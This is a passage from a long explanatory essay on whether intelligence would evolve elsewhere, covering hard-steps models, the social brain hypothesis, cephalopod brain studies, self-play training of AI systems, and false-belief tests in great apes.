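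When Quanta Magazine asked Kershenbaum about the problem of shared ancestry, he replied that the common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which he described as "a little slime ball", was also the ancestor of nearly every animal on Earth, apart from corals, jellyfish and the like. If intelligence came from that ancestor, most animals should be intelligent, but few are.

Kershenbaum is right that the ancestor did not pass on intelligence itself. But Lineweaver's argument only requires that the toolkit made intelligence possible, which is consistent with most of the ancestor's descendants never developing it. Kershenbaum's answer also weakens the case that selection generally favours intelligence, because that case becomes weaker the more animals had the means to evolve intelligence but did not.

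To tell a cognitive universal from an accident of evolution on Earth, researchers would need a system that lacks the genetic toolkit animals share. Life from another planet would be ideal. Trained neural networks, which have none of those genes, are a partial substitute.

### Powell's case for repeated minds

The philosopher Rachell Powell, of Boston University, accepts much of Gould's argument but still thinks that minds may be common. She told Carroll that accidents early in evolution could have lasting effects on bodies because genes that act early in an embryo's growth set up everything that later genes build on. Once a body plan is established, changing those early genes disrupts the whole animal.

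She also distinguishes natural selection from the laws of physics. The law of gravity specifies how strongly two masses attract each other, whereas the principle of natural selection is only that better-adapted variants will tend to leave more offspring, without specifying which variants those are. She calls it a schema, a form with no particular content. No trait is best in every environment. Intelligence sometimes helps an animal to reproduce, but an animal grazing on an easy food supply sometimes does better with less of it.

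This is a serious problem for attempts to deduce what alien minds are like from natural selection alone. If Powell is right, any prediction must also assume something about the problems the aliens' ancestors faced. Evolution alone cannot imply that all evolved intelligences are curious, but it might imply curiosity in a world where useful information is hidden and worth the effort of finding.

Powell uses the term "bundling fallacy" for the common mistake of imagining aliens as whole Earth animals, even though any animal is a mixture of accidental and repeatable traits. Film-makers used to give aliens two legs and a human face, but intelligence does not imply two legs. The aliens in *Arrival* (2016) resemble octopuses, which seems more imaginative but makes the same mistake, because an octopus's body does not imply intelligence.

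Convergences have to be sorted by cause, because traits can repeat for different reasons, and only some of those reasons would apply on other planets. Powell therefore thinks some biologists are too quick to treat every repeated trait as a natural rerun of evolution and so as evidence against Gould.

She considers brains one of the more promising cases. She interprets the evidence as showing that complex brains and active bodies evolved separately at least three times, first in arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs) and later in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus. Bees can learn the abstract ideas of "same" and "different" and transfer them from shapes to smells. She also thinks there is good evidence that bees perceive a unified world of objects laid out in space, much as people do. If so, something like a mind has evolved several times in animals with very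 different bodies.

Lineweaver's claim that heads evolved only once is compatible with Powell's case if the common ancestor had some nerve cells gathered at one end but nothing much like a brain. The more of a brain that ancestor had, the weaker Powell's case becomes.

Powell's most interesting argument concerns observer selection. People had to come from a planet where intelligence evolved at least once, but not necessarily one where it evolved several times. The minds of bees and octopuses, unlike our own, are therefore evidence of how likely intelligence is to evolve. This largely resolves the problem that neither Mayr nor Sagan could solve. However, observers may still depend on whatever bees and humans both inherited, and repeated origins cannot show how common that inheritance is elsewhere. Powell does not predict civilisations, because she thinks culture that accumulates over generations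 was much less likely to develop.

### Traits that evolved only once

Many biologists reason in the other direction too, and conclude that a trait with a single origin must have been improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter reached a similar conclusion in 1983 from timing alone. Humans appeared about 5 billion years into the Sun's life of roughly 10 billion years. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution has nothing to do with the lifespan of stars, and he compared three possibilities for the average time that intelligence needs to evolve:

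- If it is much less than the Sun's lifespan, humans should have appeared much earlier.
- If it is about the same, the match between two unrelated timescales is a strange coincidence.
- If it is much more, most planets run out of time, and the few that succeed usually do so fairly late, as Earth did.

Carter chose the last of these and proposed that our ancestors had passed through one or two "hard steps", each of which would take far longer than the time available on a typical planet. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so on the few planets that complete them before their time T runs out, the final step comes on average at n/(n + 1) of T. That is half of T for one hard step, two-thirds for two, and five-sixths for five.

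Later researchers estimated that Earth will become uninhabitable in 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun dies. Humans therefore appeared 70–80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, which fits two to four hard steps. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. These are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts.

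Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, dispute Carter's assumption that nothing could have delayed the evolution of humans. Early Earth, for instance, had very little oxygen, and living things took a very long time to raise the level. Humans may have appeared late because the planet only recently became habitable for anything like them. On this view, the evolutionary steps leading to humans took a long time but were not improbable.

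They also give several reasons why a probable trait might seem to have evolved only once:

- Other origins may have died out without leaving a trace. Plants and algae owe their photosynthesis to an ancient merger with a bacterium, which biologists long thought unique. They then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had begun a similar merger about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if they had died out a billion years ago nobody would know of them.
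- The first lineage to evolve a trait may take over the opportunity and keep newcomers out.
- A successful lineage may destroy the conditions it arose in. Life probably began in an atmosphere almost free of oxygen, and photosynthesis ended those conditions for good.

In Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange*, Mills describes the argument as "raising the possibility that hard steps do not exist at all". Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their more modest claim seems right, and it makes a single origin much weaker evidence of improbability than Mayr supposed.

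The argument is less persuasive for human intelligence than for photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" by driving rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. Sagan made a similar point when he noted that Europeans destroyed Aztec civilisation before anyone could learn whether it would have built radio telescopes. But Neanderthals were very close relatives of ours, and animals had hundreds of millions of years to evolve human-like intelligence before humans existed to suppress them. Lineweaver asks who occupied the intelligence niche 500 million years ago, when the unlikely candidates included algae and jellyfish. It remains possible that some animal did evolve such intelligence, since the traces of an industrial civilisation that old might be hard to recognise, but there is no evidence for it.

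### Smart aliens, but not like us

Part of the disagreement disappears once "intelligence" is split into problem-solving and the human combination of abstract thought, language and large-scale cooperation. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, notes that estimates of the number of civilisations often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off even on planets full of complex brains. The biologist Anna Dornhaus (2026) defends a similar position in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, where she expects problem-solving to be common wherever there is life and human-like intelligence to be very rare.

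Her case for common problem-solving rests both on how often it evolved and on the fact that biologists understand fairly well when it is an advantage. Learning has drawbacks because nerve tissue uses energy, exploring takes time away from eating, and beginners make mistakes. Some solitary bees in the south-western United States feed on a single species of cactus, and they waste little time because they are born knowing what its flowers look like and how to handle them. A young bumble bee may need quite a while to work out what a flower is, but it can eventually feed from almost any kind.

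Whether a bee does better by learning or by relying on inborn knowledge depends on how its world changes. If the best food stays the same for many generations, inborn knowledge works better. If the best choice changes too quickly, or the available cues are unreliable, learning is no better than choosing at random. Learning helps between these extremes, when the best choice varies but an animal can work it out from what it senses. For example, sticklebacks that live near lake bottoms are good at learning landmarks, while those in open water, where there are no reliable landmarks, never evolved the skill.

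This is better evidence for a universal than convergence alone, because it explains why learning appears in some lineages and not others without relying on genes unique to Earth's animals. It does not help much in predicting whether learning evolved on a particular planet, because the predictability of an animal's world depends largely on its food, predators and competitors, which telescopes cannot detect. But a planet with many species would probably have some that benefit from learning.

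Dornhaus has no comparable explanation for human-like intelligence, and she thinks nobody else does either. Many other large mammals live on the African savannah, and other primates are clever and social and sometimes hunt together, but none of them developed anything close to it. Larger brains did not bring humans obvious success at first, since early populations stayed small. If every living species had an equal chance, the odds of any particular one developing human-like intelligence were about one in 10 million.

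She adds that human-like intelligence appeared perhaps only 50,000 years ago, after about 99.999% of Earth's history had passed, whereas communication is probably more than half as old as the planet. This lateness is weaker evidence that human-like intelligence is unlikely to evolve than it looks, because such intelligence first needed complex cells, animals and brains, and perhaps enough oxygen. It would have come late even if it was likely to follow once all of these were in place.

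She finds sexual selection the most plausible explanation. In this form of natural selection, traits spread because they attract mates or impress rivals. Once peahens prefer large tails, males with larger tails have more offspring even if the tails make survival harder. The preferred trait is more or less arbitrary, so different species end up with different exaggerated traits, such as tails, antlers or songs. Sexual selection would explain why human brains grew so quickly, why they brought no clear benefit to survival, and why no other species has one. It would also mean that minds like ours are about as rare among aliens as peacocks' tails.

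Sexual selection fits the facts Dornhaus lists, but it does not yet warrant much confidence as an explanation of human intelligence. Usually only peacocks have the extravagant tail, whereas both men and women have large brains, so both sexes would have to have been choosy. Dornhaus also argues that a scientific explanation of human intelligence must predict how intelligent other species will be, which this hypothesis does not yet do. Choosy mates are extremely common among animals, and sexual selection does not predict which of those species should have developed language and mathematics.

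## Whether intelligence needs a social origin

Kershenbaum told Carroll that intelligence like ours is "probably driven almost exclusively by social requirements". If that is true on every planet, all intelligent aliens had ancestors who lived in groups, and a solitary animal or a machine trained on its own would be unlikely to develop a mind like ours. The claim holds only if selection makes animals social on most planets that have animals and social life then makes some of them clever.

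### Why selection makes animals social

Group living is costly because neighbours eat the same food, and an animal that helps its neighbours pays even more. According to Macmillan's *Social Behavior*, a textbook chapter, biologists only came to understand in the 1960s how much kinship matters to such help. The biologist William Hamilton worked out that selection favours a gene for helping if

rb > c

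Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. The relatedness, r, is roughly the chance that the recipient inherited the same copy of the gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. Suppose a bird gives up one chick so that its full sister can raise three more. Then rb is 1.5 and c is 1, so the gene spreads. If the two are half-sisters, rb is only 0.75 and the gene dies out.

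Kershenbaum concedes that alien heredity could change alien sociality, and Hamilton's rule gives an idea of how much. Suppose each alien has one copy of every gene, drawn at random from one of four unrelated parents. Siblings then have a relatedness of 1/4, and selection no longer favours the bird's sacrifice. If aliens instead bud off identical copies of themselves, relatedness is 1, and selection favours any help that produces more offspring than the helper loses. Such a group may merge into a single individual, as cells did when they formed bodies, though *Darwin's aliens* argues that this happens only under extreme conditions.

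Mutual benefit, the other reason Kershenbaum gives for sociality, also works between unrelated animals. A vampire bat returns from feeding with either more blood than it needs or none, and a bat that has found none may starve. Successful bats often regurgitate blood for unsuccessful ones, and since the bats stay together for a long time, the recipient can return the favour later. The donor loses little by giving up a spare meal, which may save the recipient's life. The arrangement works better if bats can recognise a neighbour that takes blood and never gives any, so memory and judgement bring an advantage that they don't bring when clones help each other.

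### An arms race in cleverness

According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the demands of living with others drove the evolution of intelligence. The primatologist Alison Jolly proposed a version in 1966, after studying lemurs, and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey developed it in 1976. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten's 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence* emphasised manipulation and deceit. In the 1990s Robin Dunbar linked the size of primate groups to the size of the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that handles much of its complex processing. His version is called the social brain hypothesis.

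The mechanism depends on rivals being able to evolve greater intelligence. Suppose an animal's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(x − d)), where x is its skill and d is the difficulty of the task. An animal whose skill is 3 units above the fixed difficulty of opening a nut succeeds 95% of the time, and one more unit raises this only to 98%. The drawbacks of the extra brain tissue may well outweigh that gain. Now let d be the skill of a rival. Two equal rivals each win half their contests, and a mutant with one more unit wins 73%. Once its descendants have taken over, everyone is back to 50%, and the next unit again adds 23 percentage points. Brains therefore keep growing until the drawbacks of more tissue match this advantage.

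The argument requires rivals, but a solitary animal may have plenty of them, since predators and prey can push each other in the same way. Living in a group also doesn't guarantee rivalry. Worker ants live in enormous societies, but *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* points out that sterile workers don't face the reproductive competition that can require coalitions and social skill in other animals. Division of labour may even make each worker's life mentally simpler as the colony grows, though the evidence from ant brains is mixed.

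### Tests in groups of animals

The broadest test supports the hypothesis. *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) combined 584 estimates of how strongly sociality and cognition are related, drawn from 103 studies covering 17 orders of animals. The relationship was positive across species, among members of the same species, and in studies of how individuals develop. Its strength did not differ significantly between studies of brains and studies of performance, or between captive and wild animals.

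Social life may improve only a fairly narrow range of abilities, however. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested 96 animals from six species. Species that typically live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. This is good evidence that group living favours social skill, but it is a problem for the argument that group living leads to technology such as radio telescopes, which requires a great deal of nonsocial skill.

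Comparing populations of one species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares two populations of a small cichlid fish that shelters in empty shells on the bed of Lake Tanganyika. A fish had about six neighbours within 50 centimetres where shells were dense, and about one where they were sparse. The crowded fish interacted socially about seven times as often but fed at much the same rate. Among the 43 fish whose brains the researchers measured, an average-sized fish from the crowded population had a brain about 17% larger. With only two populations, any other difference between the sites could explain this result. Fish brains also respond to experience, so the crowded fish may have grown larger brains during their lifetimes without any evolved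 difference.

Carnivores fit the hypothesis less well. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* found no link between sociality and overall brain size. Bears and the weasel family have relatively large brains although they are mostly solitary. But the more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, the part of the brain that includes the neocortex.

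### Fruit, leaves and company

The social brain hypothesis began with primates and has been most disputed there. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, Alex DeCasien describes becoming interested as a doctoral student, when she noticed that two studies claimed to support the hypothesis with conflicting results. One had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other in species where both sexes have several mates. If the hypothesis can accommodate either result, it doesn't predict much about which mating systems go with large brains.

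DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) tested the question again in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They used more than 140 species, while older studies had used at most 43, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What Really Made Primate Brains So Big*. Once body size and shared ancestry were accounted for, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and neither group size nor mating system explained the differences in brain size. Fruit grows in patches, ripens at particular times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more thought than eating leaves. It also provides more energy for the brain.

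Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, objected that the statistical methods in most such studies assume brains adapt instantly when a species changes its way of life. Their model allows a lag, so a species that recently took up leaf-eating may still have a brain the size of a fruit-eater's. In 128 species, diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of the variation in brain size left after allowing for body size. Relative to body size, brains became larger in lineages that moved to more complex social systems and smaller in those that moved to eating leaves. Larger groups by themselves were associated with very slightly smaller brains, an effect that came from lemurs and their relatives.

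Grabowski and colleagues suspect that leaf-eaters have small brains because digesting leaves takes a large gut, which leaves less energy for the brain. If so, diet affects whether an animal has enough energy for a large brain, but it is weak evidence of what the brain is for. A species that gets this energy from fruit could still need its large brain to deal with allies and rivals.

### Simulating the human brain

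Correlations cannot establish whether large groups favoured large brains or large brains made large groups possible. In 2018, González-Forero and Gardner tried to avoid this problem in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* by simulating the evolution of brain size from estimates of how much energy brains use. In their model, a female divides her energy at each age among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain acquires and stores more skills, which bring in more energy. She uses these skills in four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, and with a partner against another pair.

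The researchers tried every mixture of the four kinds of challenge to find the one that produced human-sized brains and bodies. The best mixture was about 60% individual challenges against nature, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups, and essentially no competition between individuals. More cooperation led to smaller brains, because an animal can rely on its partner's skills and spend less energy on its own.

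The model also gives a reason to doubt that arms races reliably produce large brains. When competition was frequent, clever rivals sometimes made energy so hard to obtain that growing a brain was no longer worth the energy it required, and selection favoured reproducing early with hardly any brain. In other runs, brain size rose and fell in cycles.

Dunbar responded "garbage in, garbage out", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Can simulating evolution on a computer explain our enormous brains?*. He argued that the hard part of social life is coordination, where the group has to stay together and agree on what to do, and that cooperation is a consequence of living in groups. The primatologist Susanne Shultz objected to separating social challenges from ecological ones, since primates solve many ecological problems socially. She thought the results fitted a "socio-ecological" brain better. Robert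 Barton, an evolutionary anthropologist, admired the ambition but doubted that anyone knew enough to build an accurate model, or that the same forces acted throughout.

Dunbar's point about coordination seems the most damaging. The model does not include the work of keeping a group together, so it could not have shown whether this work favours large brains. The 60% may also partly reflect social learning. Human-sized brains evolved in the model only when individuals kept benefiting from learning as their skills accumulated, and González-Forero and Gardner suggest that learning from other people made this possible.

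*Why did the human brain size evolve?*, by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, changes the interpretation again with a later version of the model. In this version, selection acts directly only on fertility, which depends on the number of mature follicles in the ovaries. The brain grows as a by-product because it develops together with the follicles. On this account, the challenges are conditions in which large brains evolve, but selection did not favour large brains for meeting them.

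### Large brains without company

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are a better test of whether large brains need a social origin. They have some of the largest brains among invertebrates relative to body size, yet most live largely alone, reproduce once and die young. Many species eat their own kind. Parents provide little or no care, so the young have few chances to learn from them.

Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, read 3,933 papers and gathered data on the 79 species with usable measurements of adult brains. They registered their predictions before running the analysis. After allowing for body size, ancestry and how much researchers had studied each species, they found that species living on or near the seafloor had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger, on a logarithmic scale, than those in open water (plausible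 range 0.08 to 1.07). Species from shallower water also tended to have larger brains. Species that live in schools had brains 0.26 standard deviations smaller than solitary ones, but the range ran from 0.60 smaller to 0.17 larger, so sociality may have had no effect.

The estimate for sociality was almost the same among the 54 species of squid and cuttlefish alone, so the result doesn't depend on octopuses, which are mostly solitary and have large brains. More seriously, the habitat result doesn't establish cause and effect. Shallow seafloors have more food and a greater variety of it, which might favor the evolution of large brains or merely supply the energy they need. Species with large brains might also be better at moving into such places.

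Speechley and colleagues' studies were overwhelmingly of mammals and birds, as Basava and colleagues point out, so both results can be right. Sociality may matter only in some lineages. That is enough to refute the claim that large brains always need a social origin, but it does not refute Kershenbaum's claim about human-like intelligence, because no octopus has anything like human intelligence.

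Octopuses also have rivals, even though they don't live in societies. They hunt, hide from predatory fish and compete with fish for food, so the arms race could have taken place between species. Some squid and cuttlefish also deceive each other when mating.

### A model with three outcomes

Basava and colleagues took their predictions from a mathematical model by Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. The model treats brains as stores of useful knowledge, such as where food is or how to avoid a predator. Brains are costly, larger ones can hold more, and knowledge helps an animal to survive and breed. An animal with brain size b and knowledge a dies before breeding with probability

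d = (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ measures how much knowledge improves survival. An animal with a brain of size 50 and nothing in it has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 1, filling half the brain reduces this to 15% and filling all of it to 9%. If λ is 2, as in a place where a little know-how yields a lot of food, a full brain reduces the risk to about 3%. A rich environment can therefore pay for a large brain without any companions.

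Animals can get knowledge by trial and error or by copying others. Suppose an animal working alone fills 70% of its brain's capacity on average, which is 35 units of knowledge for a brain that can hold 50. If copying preserves 90% of what the other animal knows, copying an average neighbour yields only 31.5 units, less than working alone. Copying an exceptional neighbour who knows 45 units yields 40.5. Copying is therefore better only when some animal already knows enough more than the learner would find alone, the copies are accurate, and learners can choose whom to copy.

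Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups of ten animals for 200,000 generations under many different settings, usually starting with animals that learned only by themselves. The simulated species ended up in one of three regimes:

- In the asocial regime, which was the most common, animals mostly learned alone. Their brains could still become large if knowledge paid well.
- In the social regime, animals mostly copied others. Larger groups then had more to copy, so brain size and group size were closely linked, with a correlation of 0.72, against 0.42 among species that mostly learned alone.
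- In the runaway regime, copied knowledge grew beyond what any individual could have worked out, which favoured larger brains to hold it, which allowed still more knowledge to build up.

The runaway regime, which is meant to represent humans, was rare. When the simulation started with lone learners, the regime required almost perfect copying, ancestors that were already good at learning alone, an environment that rewarded knowledge, and only a slight breeding advantage for the most knowledgeable animals. With a stronger advantage, populations tended to get stuck as large-brained lone learners and often went extinct.

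The cephalopod data fit the asocial regime but are a fairly weak test of the model. Basava and colleagues use the model to predict a weak, absent or negative relationship between sociality and brain size, which rules out little. The predicted link between brain size and rich habitats is more definite, but it also follows from older ecological theories.

The model is more useful for separating two meanings of "social origin". In the arms race, other animals matter because they are hard to beat, whereas in this model they matter because they know things. Muthukrishna and colleagues complain that researchers have grouped several distinct mechanisms under the social brain label, including deception, coordination and competition between groups. An alien species or a trained system could have one of these without the others.

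### What brain size leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence uses brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, and the result can depend on which measure of brain size researchers use. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 analyses of primate brains. Social measures were related to the neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex compared with the rest of the brain, in all 6 analyses that tested it, but to brain size relative to body size in only 7 of 15. Leaf-eating was associated with a small brain relative to body size in 6 of 7 analyses.

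Shultz and Dunbar argue that dividing brain size by body size changes the question. A large body needs more brain to run it, but a species can also have a high relative brain size because its body shrank. Absolute brain size and neocortex size predicted performance on cognitive tests much better than relative brain size did. This explains much of the conflict with DeCasien and colleagues, whose diet data Shultz and Dunbar also criticise as inconsistent. But Shultz and Dunbar are leading proponents of the social brain hypothesis, which their review defends. The review also mostly combined published significance levels, many from overlapping sets of brains, and unpublished negative results may be missing.

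Brain volume does not measure how many nerve cells a brain has or how they connect. Crows and parrots have small brains, but their nerve cells are packed so densely that these birds may rival primates in processing power. Octopuses are even harder to judge by brain volume, because most of their nerve cells are in their arms, outside the brain that Basava and colleagues measured.

A more direct test would compare individuals. *Linking social attention to reproductive state and future reproduction in female monkeys* points out that if selection favours social intelligence, animals with more of it should survive or reproduce better than others in the same population. Few of the studies above measured whether they do.

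### Rivals without reproduction

Trained systems often get their rivals from self-play, in which a system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way in 2017, without reproducing or training on human games. It started from the rules and random moves and went on to beat the strongest existing programs.

The arms-race formula explains why self-play works so well. A player 5 units weaker than its opponent wins fewer than 1% of games, and improving by one unit raises this to only about 2%, so a beginner gets almost no useful signal from playing a master. Against an equal opponent, every improvement makes a visible difference, and in self-play the opponent is a copy of the player, so the two are always about equal. Yet this rivalry made AlphaZero good only at chess and gave it nothing like a social mind, because chess never rewards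 a player for remembering a favour or working out whom to trust.

Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2019 that richer interactions could go further. Each agent's new strategy changes the problem the others have to solve, and they called the resulting series of challenges an "autocurriculum". The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known example. They trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes and ramps, and rewarded them only for hiding or finding. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps away first. Eventually the seekers discovered they could ride on top of a box, and the hiders learned to lock the boxes too.

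For comparison, the researchers put agents in a similar world without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved objects around but showed much less sign of using them as tools, so rivalry seems to have contributed to tool use. Still, no new strategies appeared once the hiders had locked everything, and the agents had only a modest head start on other tasks. Hide-and-seek is also closer to hunting than to social life. Teammates shared a reward, so they had little reason to cheat each other, much like the cells of a body.

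More recent work applies self-play to language models. In *Absolute Zero*, published in 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both set programming problems and solve them, while a computer checked the answers by running the code. The model's reward for setting a problem was 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, or zero if every attempt failed. A problem solved in two attempts out of eight therefore received 0.75. This keeps the problems slightly too hard for the solver to solve reliably, as a good rival would, and the model improved at programming and mathematics without any new human-written problems.

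Bo Liu and colleagues reported in *SPIRAL*, also from 2025, that language models got better at mathematics after playing simple games, such as a miniature form of poker, against themselves. This may mean that competition in one area can improve reasoning in another. But Rulin Shao and colleagues found that same year that a model from the same family, Alibaba's Qwen, improved at mathematics even when its rewards were random, so some of the gain in *SPIRAL* may have come from bringing out abilities the model already had.

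### Are checkable problems a solitary route?

Many language models now train without a rival or partner, on problems that a program can check, such as proofs and code. This training looks like the asocial regime.

These models, however, have already learned from human text. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, its January 2025 model, for correct answers without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The model learned to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps. But it had already been trained on text, and other researchers soon found that such models sometimes check their own work before any reward training. The models may have learned to do this from people who showed their working. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' terms, language models are extreme social learners that do some trial and error afterwards.

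Narrower abilities can develop without social interaction. DeepMind's AlphaTensor, from 2022, treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) as a game for one player. It read no human text and practised partly on randomly generated examples, yet it found methods that mathematicians had missed. Discovering something new therefore doesn't require a society or a rival if the problem is well defined and every attempt gets a reliable score. But people had to choose the problem and write the scoring rule, and AlphaTensor can't do anything else. The systems with broad abilities all learned from human text first, so they are not evidence that general intelligence can develop alone.

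## Theory of mind in evolved animals and in trained models

Some biologists expect any evolved intelligence to have theory of mind, because inferring the hidden states behind others' actions is useful when those actions affect one's success. An animal competing for food, for example, usually can't observe everything it needs, as a chess program can from the board. Its rival's next move depends on what the rival wants and knows, which the animal can't see.

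Suppose a chimpanzee can go for only one of two pieces of food, and a stronger rival will take any piece it knows about. If the rival saw someone hide only one piece, a chimpanzee that can tell which piece the rival knows about gets a meal every time, while one that chooses at random gets a meal half the time. Apes seem to make this distinction. According to *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, apes tend to go for food that a dominant animal can't see or did not see anyone hide.

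An animal could respond to what a rival knows by following separate rules that link each cue to each response. Suppose five cues indicate that a rival knows about some food, and five decisions depend on it, such as whether to eat now, hide the food or stay away. Separate rules would need 25 links. An internal state that stands for "the rival knows" would need only ten, five in and five out, and each newly learned cue would improve all five decisions. Andrew Whiten proposed using such a state as a test for theory of mind in animals that can't talk, as Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) explain in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*.

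This argument doesn't depend on reproduction, so it should also apply to a trained system that has to predict agents with hidden goals and knowledge. The argument is weaker for a system, evolved or not, that relies on only a few cues, because a short list of rules would work just as well.

### A false-belief test, step by step

The best-known test of theory of mind is a short play with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved it.

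The test depends on Sally being wrong about where the marble is. If she had watched Anne move it, a child could answer correctly just by knowing where the marble was. The table shows what an observer would predict in each case, depending on what the observer tracks.

| What the observer uses | Sally watched the move | Sally was away |
|---|---|---|
| Where the marble is | Box | Box |
| Whether Sally saw the move | Box | No definite prediction |
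| What Sally believes | Box | Basket |
| A rule that people search where they last saw a thing | Box | Basket |

An animal that represents Sally's false belief expects her to make a particular mistake, whereas one that only tracks what others see can know she is ignorant without expecting that mistake. But the last two rows of the table are identical, so passing the test doesn't rule out a learned rule about behaviour. Most of the dispute over animals comes from this problem.

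Some animals respond to more than visible movements. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a man who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzee usually rushed to that bucket ahead of him. It stayed where it was for longer if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, presumably because it thought he was going to fetch the walkie-talkie. The man's movements were the same in both cases, so the chimpanzees seem to have interpreted them in terms of a goal. This doesn't show that chimpanzees understand false beliefs, which are quite different from goals.

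Children in Western countries usually begin to pass the Sally-Anne test at about age four. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, report that children in some other cultures pass it up to four years later. Tests that only measure where a child looks give more similar results across cultures, and some studies using them have found signs of false-belief understanding before age two. These tests need no language, so researchers could adapt them for apes.

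### What apes expect a mistaken person to do

*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) tested chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans by tracking their eyes while they watched videos. To hold the apes' attention, the videos showed a fight between a man and someone in an ape costume, whom the researchers called King Kong. In one video, King Kong hid in one of two haystacks while the man watched. After the man went away, King Kong moved to the other haystack and then left the scene. When the man came back, he walked towards the space between the haystacks, giving no hint of which one he would search.

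King Kong's final exit left both haystacks empty, so an ape could not pass by looking at his true location. In another version, the man saw King Kong move between the haystacks and missed only his exit. The correct haystack was then the last one King Kong had used instead of the first, so an ape that always looked at the first haystack, or always at the last, would fail one of the versions.

Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man would wrongly expect to find King Kong. A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 10% of the time. In a second experiment, with a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man would expect to find the stone, which would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Combining the experiments strengthened the evidence, but 10 apes in the first and 8 in the second looked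 at neither place.

Krupenye and colleagues acknowledged that the apes might have used the rule in the last row of the table. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes had proposed a test, now known as the goggles test, to separate the two explanations. An animal first finds out for itself whether it can see through an unfamiliar object, then watches someone else use an object that looks the same. It has never seen how others behave with this object, so it has to apply its own experience of seeing.

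Kano, Krupenye and colleagues ran this test in 2019 with 47 apes and a cloth barrier, and reported it in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Half the apes learned that they could see through the cloth from close up, and the other half learned that they couldn't. All the apes then watched the same video, in which the man hid behind the barrier while King Kong moved and then removed an object. Only the apes that had learned that the cloth was opaque spent more time looking at the box where the man had last seen the object, as they should if they thought he had a false belief.

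This is probably the best evidence that apes use more than a rule about behaviour, but it is fragile. The two groups did not differ in where they looked first, the measure behind the 2016 result. They differed only in how long they looked at each box, among the 30 apes with usable data. Much the same team ran both studies, and most of the apes had taken part in the first one. A control experiment that Sauciuc and Persson describe strengthens the evidence, because the apes' anticipatory looks disappeared when the researchers replaced the people in the videos with inanimate objects.

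The test has a worse record with humans. The ape experiments copied a 2007 study of two-year-olds, and Josef Perner and his colleagues failed to reproduce its result in 48 children aged two to three. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025), a study involving many laboratories, tested an easier distinction, between a person who knows where something is and one who doesn't. Where 703 adults looked differed between the two cases as predicted, but where 521 toddlers looked did not. If the test misses an ability that toddlers have, an ape's failure on it would be weak evidence that apes lack that ability. But these results also make it less certain that the original successes were real.

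Tests that require apes to act give mixed results. Apes repeatedly failed to choose food correctly when the choice depended on someone's false belief. In one such design, apes succeeded when the other person's belief was true and failed when it was false, but chimpanzees in a later study using the same design did the reverse. When helping a person, apes did adjust their help to what that person believed. Apes may understand false beliefs in some limited form, but a confident claim would need replication by an independent team with new animals.

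### Birds that hide food

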